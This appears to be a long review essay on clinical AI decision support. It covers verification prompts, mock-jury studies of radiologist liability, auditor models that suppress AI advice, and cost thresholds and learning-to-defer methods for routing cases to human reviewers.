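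An instruction to verify is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that deliberately slows or redirects people's reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the "diagnostic time-out" as a medical example. These designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, an exercise in judging when to trust the AI did not help either. The ten physicians who did the exercise got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for ten others.

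The doctors' revisions suggest that seeing the AI's confidence level helped the dynamic group. The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, both more often than the control group, but the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. If both groups started with equally good diagnoses and saw the same advice, the dynamic group must have been better at choosing which advice to follow, and knowing how sure the AI was could have helped them choose. However, the groups may not have started out equal. Their first diagnoses did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, a difference of several points could easily go undetected.

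Telling people how accurate an AI is can change their behaviour, even without mentioning responsibility. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that misled them on one type of sample. In the first phase, participants who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of these samples. Those who had read that it was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those given no information misclassified 29%.

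### Did responsibility diffuse?

Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, and they accept that diffusion is only a plausible explanation for the equal group's results. One of their findings counts against it. Doctors in the equal group took less credit for the diagnoses than those in the control group, as diffusion would suggest, but so did doctors in the dynamic group, who performed best. Credit isn't the same as responsibility, though it is the closest thing the experiment measured.

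Working with AI may even have the opposite effect. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people took more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. One of these experiments asked participants to imagine assessing loan applications, so it shows how responsible people expect to feel but not how carefully they would check.

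The doctors in the equal group may also not have believed their message. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice agreed that a doctor cannot transfer medical responsibility to a language model, though some worried that using one could make them feel less responsible. One trainee thought responsibility could be truly shared only if the manufacturer accepted legal liability, which an on-screen message does not bring about.

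### What a disagreement cue would miss

The experiment cannot show whether the cue helps doctors stop unsafe advice. Liu and Wu did not deliberately insert errors into the advice, and they do not state how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was nearly always right, the 30 extra correct diagnoses came mostly from doctors accepting good advice that the control group refused. If it was often wrong, the extra diagnoses may have come from doctors rejecting bad advice. Only rejecting bad advice would raise the rate at which doctors stop unsafe advice.

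A cue that depends on disagreement also cannot appear when the doctor and the software make the same mistake. This happened in 19 of the 47 Madrid consultations where the AI's hidden suggestion was wrong. Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors might start to ignore the cue after a few months.

### Registration and group sizes

The doctors necessarily knew which message they had received, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Doctors told to verify at every disagreement would have found this easiest to guess.

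Liu and Wu registered the trial with ISRCTN in June 2026, almost five months after it ended. They say they had recorded their plans on another platform, AsPredicted, before collecting any data, but in the protocol they say only that they did so before the formal analysis. The register also lists the first enrolment as 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December, which may be a clerical error. The journal's editor accepted the late registration because the risk of bias appeared low, but warned readers that registering afterwards does not prevent researchers from changing their outcome measures.

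The equal group sizes are odd too. According to the article, a computer assigned 105 doctors by simple randomisation, and the researchers then excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving exactly 24 in every group. If each doctor had an independent one-in-four chance of joining each group, and exclusions didn't depend on group, the chance of four equal groups was about 1 in 900. Perhaps the platform kept recruiting until each group had 24 usable participants, which would probably do little harm but isn't the procedure the article describes.

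### Separating the prompt from the responsibility

A replication would have to vary the prompt and the allocation of responsibility independently, which takes six groups.

| | No prompt | "Check the case again" at disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| The doctor alone is responsible | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| The doctor and the developer share responsibility | Group 5 | Group 6 |

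If the prompt itself helps, the groups on the right should do better than those on the left by a similar margin in every row. If the allocation of responsibility matters, the rows should differ. Statements about responsibility should appear at the same point in every case, and either everyone or no one should see the AI's confidence level. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for testing the confidence display separately. The trial gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, using a nudge that combined information about the model's usual accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals.

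The researchers should plant a known number of errors in the advice so that they can calculate stop rates and false-stop rates. They should also ask the doctors how responsible they felt and whether they believed the statement. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes the responsibility people feel from the share of the outcome that their own input determines. In one condition, where the aid was far more accurate than the participants, that share was 43% when calculated from the participants' choices, compared with 12% under a model of ideal behaviour.

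The statements should also have consequences. Nobody in Liu and Wu's experiment could lose a lawsuit or a job over a wrong diagnosis, whichever message they read. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that incentives significantly reduced over-reliance. Researchers could therefore pay doctors a bonus and deduct the full cost of an error from it in one row and half the cost in another. They would need roughly 150 doctors in each row, or about 450 in all, to detect a five-point difference between rows.

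## Mock juries: whom the public blames when a radiologist misses a finding

In a mock-jury experiment, members of the public decide whether a doctor was at fault for harm to an invented patient. A group led by researchers at Brown University ran two of these experiments about radiologists. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing a finding if AI had caught it. In a case about a brain bleed, they blamed the radiologist less if they knew how often the AI was wrong, or if the radiologist had first read the scan without AI.

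### One injury, five versions of the AI

Two real lawsuits over a missed bleed will differ in the patient, the injury and the lawyers, as well as in what the AI did. Most claims also settle out of court, so there are few verdicts to compare. In a mock-jury experiment, everyone reads about the same miss and injury, and only what they read about the AI varies. Each person gets a version at random, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from the part about the AI or from chance.

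Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (*NEJM AI*) with two groups of adults living in the United States. One group of 652 judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the other, of 682, judged one who had missed lung cancer. Everyone answered a single question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", as quoted in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

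The shares siding with the patient come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and wrongly clears 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
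| AI caught it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Each group had about 130 people, so only differences of roughly 12 percentage points or more can be distinguished from chance. When the AI had caught the finding, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 points higher than without AI in the bleed case and 13 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, the share was slightly lower than without AI, but chance could explain that difference.

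Participants judged a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct alarm (a false stop) than for accepting a wrong all-clear (letting an unsafe output through), even though the patient suffers the same injury either way. The difference was 23 points in the bleed case and 15 in the cancer case. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore lean towards agreeing with the software. Juries would never offset this by rewarding a radiologist who was right to overrule the AI, because that patient is unharmed and has no reason to sue.

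### Error rates as evidence

In the table, the false discovery rate is the share of the AI's alarms that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its all-clears that are wrong.

Suppose software flags 100 head scans for bleeding and clears 900. If 50 of the flagged scans show no bleed, the false discovery rate is 50/100, or 50%. If 9 of the cleared scans do show one, the false omission rate is 9/900, or 1%. Participants read these rates.

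In the bleed case, disclosing the AI's error rates reduced the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by 24 percentage points when the AI had caught the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer case the drops were only 6 and 7 points, and with groups of this size either could be due to chance. Only the bleed results therefore support Bernstein's remark, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, that the rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability."

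Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" but have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false discovery rate well but the false omission rate less well, because an AI whose all-clears are right 99% of the time sounds very good. Perhaps participants reasoned that a bleed missed by such accurate software must have been hard to see.

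A false discovery rate of 50% is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. In the example, about 6% of all patients (59 of 1,000) have a bleed, compared with half of the flagged patients. A flagged patient is therefore more than eight times as likely to have a bleed as the average patient, which is a good reason to look again before clearing the patient for a drug that worsens bleeding. A patient's lawyer would point out to the participants, who heard that half of the alarms are false, that the other half are true.

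Both rates depend on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. If a hospital used the same software on patients among whom bleeds were ten times rarer, and it detected bleeds and recognised normal scans as well as before, the false discovery rate would rise to about 91% and the false omission rate would fall to about 0.1%. A lawyer could cite either figure in a radiologist's defence, even though the software would be no better or worse.

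The error rate also depends on how the errors are counted. In the breast-screening data analysed in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, 223 of the 85,220 patients whom the AI would have ruled out had cancer, a false omission rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, and counting only the 141 they caught gives a "net" rate of 0.17%. An expert witness could honestly defend either figure. A hospital that may need such a rate in court would do better to measure its own beforehand, for instance by shadow running, than to use the developer's.

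### Reading the scan twice

The second experiment tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026, after a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, so the patient first has a CT scan of the brain. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

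In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. About 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double reading, a difference of 22 points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

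The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice seems to remove most or all of the penalty for overruling the AI. These figures come from separate experiments, but both used the same case, and the result for the single-reading group (75%) was close to that for its counterpart in the earlier experiment (73%).

It isn't obvious that reading the scan twice should reduce blame, since the radiologist who did so missed the bleed both times, the second time after a correct warning from the AI. The radiologist in both versions overruled the AI, which doesn't fit Carey's suggestion in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that participants penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp its finding. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of care or independent judgement, but the researchers did not ask for their reasons.

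The double reading also changed two things, since the radiologist read the scan more often and read it first without AI. The preprint allows for this by saying that the penalty shrinks when the radiologist reads twice, "or at least" gives an interpretation before using AI. A third group could separate the two effects by judging a radiologist who read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that no one knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the bleed too.

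### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

An earlier mock-jury experiment seems more encouraging. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) concluded that doctors can reduce their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to provide standard care. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

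Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The pattern in the four average ratings is easy to see when they are sorted by the dose the patient received.

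| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when they followed the AI's recommendation, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. A doctor whose AI recommends the standard dose therefore has two reasons to give it. When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, the two reasons conflict, and doctors who gave the standard dose anyway were rated no higher than those who followed the AI (4.55 against 5.09).

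Accepting the AI's advice helped in this experiment, while agreeing with the AI made no clear difference to the radiologists. This may be because Tobia and colleagues had no group without AI, so they could compare accepting advice only with rejecting it. The radiology results agree with theirs on that comparison, since participants judged the radiologist who overruled the AI much more harshly than the one who agreed with it.

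The radiology experiment also shows where that gap comes from, because it included a condition with no AI. Compared with that condition, 17 of the 23 points in the bleed case are a penalty for overruling the AI, and only 6 are a possible benefit of agreeing with it. In the cancer case the split is about 13 and 2. If chemotherapy is similar, the doctors who accepted the advice mainly avoided the penalty for rejecting it, rather than gaining protection from the AI. In both chemotherapy scenarios where the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice had been right, as it was for the radiologist who dismissed the alarm.

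A doctor who gives the standard dose can say that most colleagues would have done the same, even if the patient is harmed, but a radiologist who overlooks a bleed can't cite a standard of care that recommends overlooking it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it themselves.

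In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the chemotherapy experiment with 1,202 Americans. They found the same ordering of the four scenarios, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, but the question was also worded differently, and exclusions removed nearly half of the American sample.

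### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

A real jury spends days on a case that these participants read in minutes. It hears one expert say that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed and another say that many would have missed it, and it probably sees the scan. If Berlin is right, seeing the scan would lead more jurors to side with the patient. Experts could also argue about the AI's error rates, which the participants were given as fact.

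Jurors also deliberate, which could magnify a difference in individual judgments. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those in the double-reading experiment. Before any discussion, a majority would side with the patient on about 94% of juries after a single reading and on about 47% after a double reading. If juries usually reach the verdict their initial majority favored, the workflow would affect verdicts far more than the 22-point gap suggests. Discussion might instead remove the effect, for example if one juror points out that the radiologist missed the bleed twice.

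The experiments measure only part of perceived liability, because participants judged the doctor's conduct but not whether it caused the harm. The radiology participants could also blame only the doctor, since the question did not mention the hospital or the developer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the AI and the AI itself, though the cases were outside medicine, such as a loss of data. A third of them assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user. If people do the same in medical cases, where the user is the doctor, they will help to create the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

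All this evidence on jurors is American. In England, a judge decides a clinical negligence case without a jury, so opinions like those of Shared CAIRE's reviewers matter more there than the public's. Tacconelli and colleagues also recruited 248 German physicians, which allows a partial comparison, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion on the standard of care is often decisive. The physicians were on average 0.67 points more lenient than the American public, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.31, against 6.03 for accepting it). Leaving the judgement to professionals may therefore reduce the penalty without removing it. However, these physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

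English judges may soon have real cases to consider. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may be a factor.

### Workflows that look blameless

Hospitals have a financial reason to act on these results. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* puts the average payment in recent American radiology cases at about $344,000. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both radiology experiments, calls such findings vital for hospitals choosing a workflow or deciding whether to settle. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice of workflow as a trade-off between reading time and legal liability.

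That trade-off leaves out patients' safety. The patient in the double-reading experiment suffered brain damage in both versions, so the experiment cannot show that a second reading prevents harm. According to Carey, the researchers expect double reading to make radiologists less likely to be swayed by the AI, and so presumably more accurate. That is plausible, but in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help people classify heart sounds.

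A hospital could also adopt double reading in name only. The participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but nothing suggests they learned how long each reading took. A radiologist with a long queue could glance at each scan for a few seconds before opening the AI's result, and the file would still show two readings.

Fear of liability can change how radiologists read images. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists decide which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had made up. Those results included false alarms on eight healthy patients and false all-clears on four patients with cancer.

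| Session | Healthy patients sent for a scan after a false alarm | Cancers missed after a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept on file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept on file, suspicious area outlined | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in every session, and somewhat more when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file. For false alarms, that difference was statistically significant. But the analysis covers only five radiologists, the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two of 40 readings, and nobody could really sue them. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the radiologists were protecting themselves, because a record of the AI's alarm could later be used as evidence against a radiologist who had dismissed it. That caution leads to unnecessary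 scans and worry for patients.

Deleting the AI's results would destroy the record a hospital needs to explain an error to a patient, or to notice that the software keeps making the same one, although it would also reduce this pressure and leave the patient's lawyer with less evidence. Outlining the suspicious area is a more promising option because it keeps the record intact and was associated with fewer missed cancers (20.7% against 33.0%). However, the session with outlines always came last, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

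Virtual Radiologic, an American company that reads scans for hospitals, keeps the first reading independent without requiring a second reading of every scan. Carey reports that the company runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first, who makes the final decision. In the stroke case, this would protect the patient only if it happened before the drug was given. If the first radiologist stood by a wrong report, this workflow might also look worse in court than a simple double reading, because the file could show that both the AI and a colleague had objected.

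A hospital can test whether a workflow protects patients as well as protecting the hospital in court. Bernstein recommends having the same radiologists read the same cases under each workflow, which would show how many findings they miss, how many false alarms they follow and how long they take. Mock jurors could then judge a missed finding under each workflow. If the safest workflow for patients looks bad to jurors, the hospital should keep it and prepare to defend it, using its own error rates and the results of the reading test as evidence.

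## Computer simulation of when software should withhold its advice or call a clinician

Double reading treats every scan alike, although software is more likely to be wrong about some scans than others. A hospital could instead have the software hide its advice, or call a clinician, only when an error is likely. Testing many such rules with real staff would be slow and expensive, so researchers use computer models in which simulated clinicians respond to AI advice about patients from old records.

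Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested an auditor, a second model that predicts when the AI is likely to be wrong and suppresses its output. With a realistic AI, suppression helped the simulated team when the AI was less accurate than the clinicians and hurt it when the AI was more accurate. Suppression beat both simpler policies, showing all the advice and showing none, in only one of four comparisons.

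### A model that checks another model

The records came from emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, when staff decide how urgently a patient needs care, the AI predicted whether the patient would die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours. About 6% had one of these outcomes. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days, and about half did. Each task had roughly 60,000 records from Nashville and more than 360,000 from Boston.

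The realistic AI was a set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that looked up the right answer and gave it 95% of the time.

The researchers trained the AI on three-quarters of the records, noted which of its predictions on those same records were wrong, and trained the auditor to recognise them. One version of the auditor was a simple statistical model that used the AI's predicted risk, the AI's uncertainty and the clinician's own judgement. Another used decision trees, and a third used the same kind of trees but looked for predictions with high uncertainty. The researchers tested everything on the remaining quarter and repeated the process 30 times with different splits.

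Brown and colleagues caution that an auditor trained this way may underestimate how often the AI will fail, because an AI usually makes fewer errors on the records it learned from than on new patients. For the third auditor, the researchers labelled about half of the training predictions "high uncertainty", so how much advice it hid depended on that cut-off and had little to do with how often the AI was wrong or how much harm an error would do.

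### Clinicians made of two rules

The clinicians' own decisions came from the records. At triage, these were scores on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and at discharge they were decisions to admit patients or send them home. Two rules then determined how the simulated clinicians responded to the AI:

- They always accepted its prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time, at random.
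- They changed their decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. A triage score of 2 became 1, and a score of 3, 4 or 5 became 2. A patient they had planned to send home was admitted.

Suppose the AI wrongly predicts that a 75-year-old and a healthy 30-year-old, both with sprained ankles and scored at level 4, will need intensive care. The older patient moves to level 2 every time, and the younger patient does so one time in five.

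The first rule draws on research into which computer alerts clinicians accept, and on advice from an emergency physician on the team. The second reflects evidence that clinicians hesitate, for legal reasons, to dismiss a warning. This fits the mock jurors' harsh view of radiologists who overruled a correct alarm.

However, when two patients are similar, the simulated clinicians are as likely to accept a false warning as a true one. The intensive-care doctors at Imperial stopped far more of the unsafe doses than of the safe ones. Because real clinicians can reject some bad advice themselves, suppression probably looks more useful in this simulation than it would in practice.

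### Suppression compared with simpler policies

Brown and colleagues' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the realistic AI, with the best of the three auditors in the last column.

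| | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Team, all advice shown | Team, best auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

About nine-tenths of the largest improvement, from 0.814 to 0.914 at discharge in Nashville, came from undoing the damage the AI had done, since the clinicians scored 0.905 without AI. In Boston, the clinicians would have done best at discharge with the model switched off. At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, even the best auditor removed at least half of the benefit of showing the AI's advice.

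Picking the best auditor afterwards also makes suppression look better than it would in practice, because a hospital would have to choose an auditor in advance, and no auditor was best everywhere. At triage in Nashville, the team scored 0.941 when it saw all of the oracle's advice, but only 0.772 with the second auditor, which was exactly what clinicians scored without AI. That auditor had apparently suppressed all the advice that would have made a difference, even though the oracle was right 95% of the time.

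A hospital could therefore learn most of what it needs by comparing the AI with its own clinicians on past cases before it builds an auditor. It should also check that the comparison is fair. If a clinician correctly scores a patient as urgent and prompt treatment keeps that patient out of intensive care, the score will look like a mistake in the records. The discharge results are also puzzling, because a 30-day return rate of about half is very high and the decision to admit someone predicts their return surprisingly well. If the recorded outcome overlaps with the admission itself, the results overstate how well the clinicians did.

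The researchers also checked whether errors differed by patients' race, age or gender, by averaging the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. An auditor could in principle withhold useful advice mainly for one group of patients. That did not happen here, but when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, suppressing advice made the team no fairer than the clinicians alone.

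Brown and colleagues stress that no real clinicians took part. They varied the 20% acceptance rate and found similar results, but did not test changing or removing either rule. Real clinicians might learn that any advice they see has passed a check, and trust it more. If the AI then deteriorated and nobody updated the auditor, that extra trust would do harm. The researchers propose a trial in which clinicians see all of the AI's advice, only the advice that passes the auditor, or none.

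### When a review is worth its cost

Hiding bad advice doesn't help a clinician who would have been wrong without it, and it isn't possible when the software acts without a clinician. Instead, the software can escalate the case to a reviewer. A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile.

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, s the chance that the reviewer catches the error, H the harm avoided by catching it, and c the cost of a review in the same units as H. A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit is p × s × H. It is worth doing when

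p × s × H > c, or equivalently p > c / (s × H).

If H = 100 and c = 1, preventing the harm is worth 100 reviews. With s = 0.83, the stop rate of the Imperial doctors, the threshold is 1/83, or 1.2%. With s = 0.5, it is 1/50, or 2%.

A less reliable reviewer should see fewer cases because each review achieves less. The software's outputs remain just as dangerous, so a hospital in this position should look for a better reviewer or stop using the software for cases where errors would be serious.

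If reviewers also stop 29% of safe outputs, as they did at Imperial, and each false stop costs as much as a review, the 1.2% threshold rises to about 1.5%.

Limited staff time raises it further. For example, software might produce 1,000 outputs a day, with H = 100, c = 1 and s = 0.83.

| Chance of error | Outputs per day | Expected errors | Benefit per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16.6 |
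| 5% | 80 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.2% | 700 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Under the rule, staff should review the first three rows, 300 outputs in all, and would catch about 10 of the 13.4 errors. If they have time for only 100 reviews, they should review the first two rows and will catch between six and seven errors. This limit raises the threshold from 1.2% to somewhere between 2% and 5%. Each of the 200 skipped reviews would have brought a benefit of 1.7 for a cost of 1, so the hospital has good reason to hire another reviewer.

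The threshold can also change s, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Only 4% of the 300 outputs above the threshold are wrong, compared with a third at Imperial. The hospital should therefore measure the stop rate on the mix of cases that its own threshold produces, with reviewers working at their normal speed.

### Adding queues and delays

The formula uses a fixed penalty for each review, but a review also delays other patients, and the delay grows quickly as staff get busier. Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist needs an average of 10 minutes for each. In the simplest queueing model, a scan waits an average of 10 minutes if the radiologist is busy half the time, 40 minutes if busy 80% of the time and 90 minutes if busy 90% of the time. A few extra reviews therefore add little to the wait when the radiologist is busy half the time, but a lot when the figure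 is already 90%.

Simulating the workflow shows these delays. APLUS ML, a software library from 2023, moves simulated patients through a clinic step by step to estimate whether a model's benefits outweigh its costs. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the library to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, using records from 4,452 patients. In the simulation, about 35 patients visit each day for 500 days. The model scores each patient, and the doctor gets an alert if the score is high.

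In the basic settings, the doctor reads 80% of alerts and orders a test after 95% of those. Of the patients who then need a specialist, 80% follow up on the referral. With no queue, only 61% of flagged patients who need a specialist would reach one (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80). The tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If the doctor acted on only 4%, about 3% of these patients would reach the specialist, however accurate the model was.

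Referred patients then join a queue for the specialist, who sees two patients a day, three days a week. Anyone who waits 30 days goes untreated. If doctors referred ten patients a week, the specialist could see only six, and in the long run the other four would go untreated. A more sensitive model would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of patients seen.

As in the auditor study, the simulated people are much simpler than real ones. The doctors ignore alerts at random, and the specialist always chooses the best treatment.

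Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration later extended the method in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They simulated radiology departments in which several AI tools move suspicious scans up the queue. The agency has cleared more than 87 such tools. In the brain-imaging examples, patients with the conditions that the tools look for waited much less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency generally saved more time for the most urgent one and increased delays for the others. These trade-offs are expected because reordering a queue doesn't make the radiologist read faster.

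*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol from August 2026, describes how researchers will use APLUS before anyone deploys a screening model for this connective-tissue disorder. They will try every alert threshold from 0 to 1, then vary the specialist clinic's capacity from 10 to 100 new patients a month to find where capacity becomes the bottleneck. They have no results yet. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) uses a language model in this kind of simulation to triage 368 synthetic outpatients.

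### Learning which cases to hand over

The escalation formula assumes that a reviewer sees the AI's output and corrects it. In learned deferral, software instead learns from past cases whether the AI or a clinician should make each decision.

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, an early medical example, for reading medical images. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes CoDoC as using the AI's confidence score to choose between accepting the AI's prediction and handing the case to a clinician. It learns this from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each. Suppose that on images with very high scores, the AI was right 97% of the time and radiologists 94%, while on images with middling scores, the AI was right 60% of the time and radiologists 85%. CoDoC would accept the AI's predictions for the first group and hand the second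 group to clinicians.

On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two human readers without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from old records, so they don't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the cases the software passed to them.

Such systems can differ greatly in how much work they leave for people. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave a deferral system information about its uncertainty. It detected fluid around the lungs as well as an earlier method did, while handing over 36% of patients instead of 69%. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising advanced liver scarring and the AI was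 better at the early stages. Dividing the cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added a third option, in which a radiologist decides with the AI's help. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Choosing among the three raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to a radiologist. A system that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

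One version of the three-way system was given only the finding to look for, one of 14 such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and it also reached 97.5%. It must therefore have made the same choice for every patient being checked for the same finding. A hospital could write this rule as a list of 14 lines for a radiologist to check and a manager to sign.

The dataset is small, however, and because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled their readings into a single imaginary reader. The radiologist on duty at night may be much worse than that reader, or worse at different things. The researchers got the same result on two larger datasets, but had to simulate the AI's performance and its effect on the radiologists. Nobody would review the 62% of decisions that the AI made alone, so s would be zero for those.

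Newer methods try to relax the assumption that clinicians are always available and always equally good. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) deals with limited capacity, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) with tiredness, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with changes in the experts over time.

### Who decides how much a harm counts?

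The escalation threshold depends on s, H and the accuracy of p. A hospital can estimate s by seeding errors, and it can measure the accuracy of p. It needs p to be well calibrated, so that about 2% of the outputs with a predicted error risk of 2% are wrong. If an auditor reports half the true risk, an output with a 2% chance of error is reported as 1%, falls below the 1.2% threshold and is not reviewed. The AUROC would not detect this, because it depends only on how the outputs are ranked, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Checking calibration at such low risks takes a lot of data. The hospital would have to check about 3,000 outputs to estimate an error rate of 1.2% to within 0.4 percentage points.

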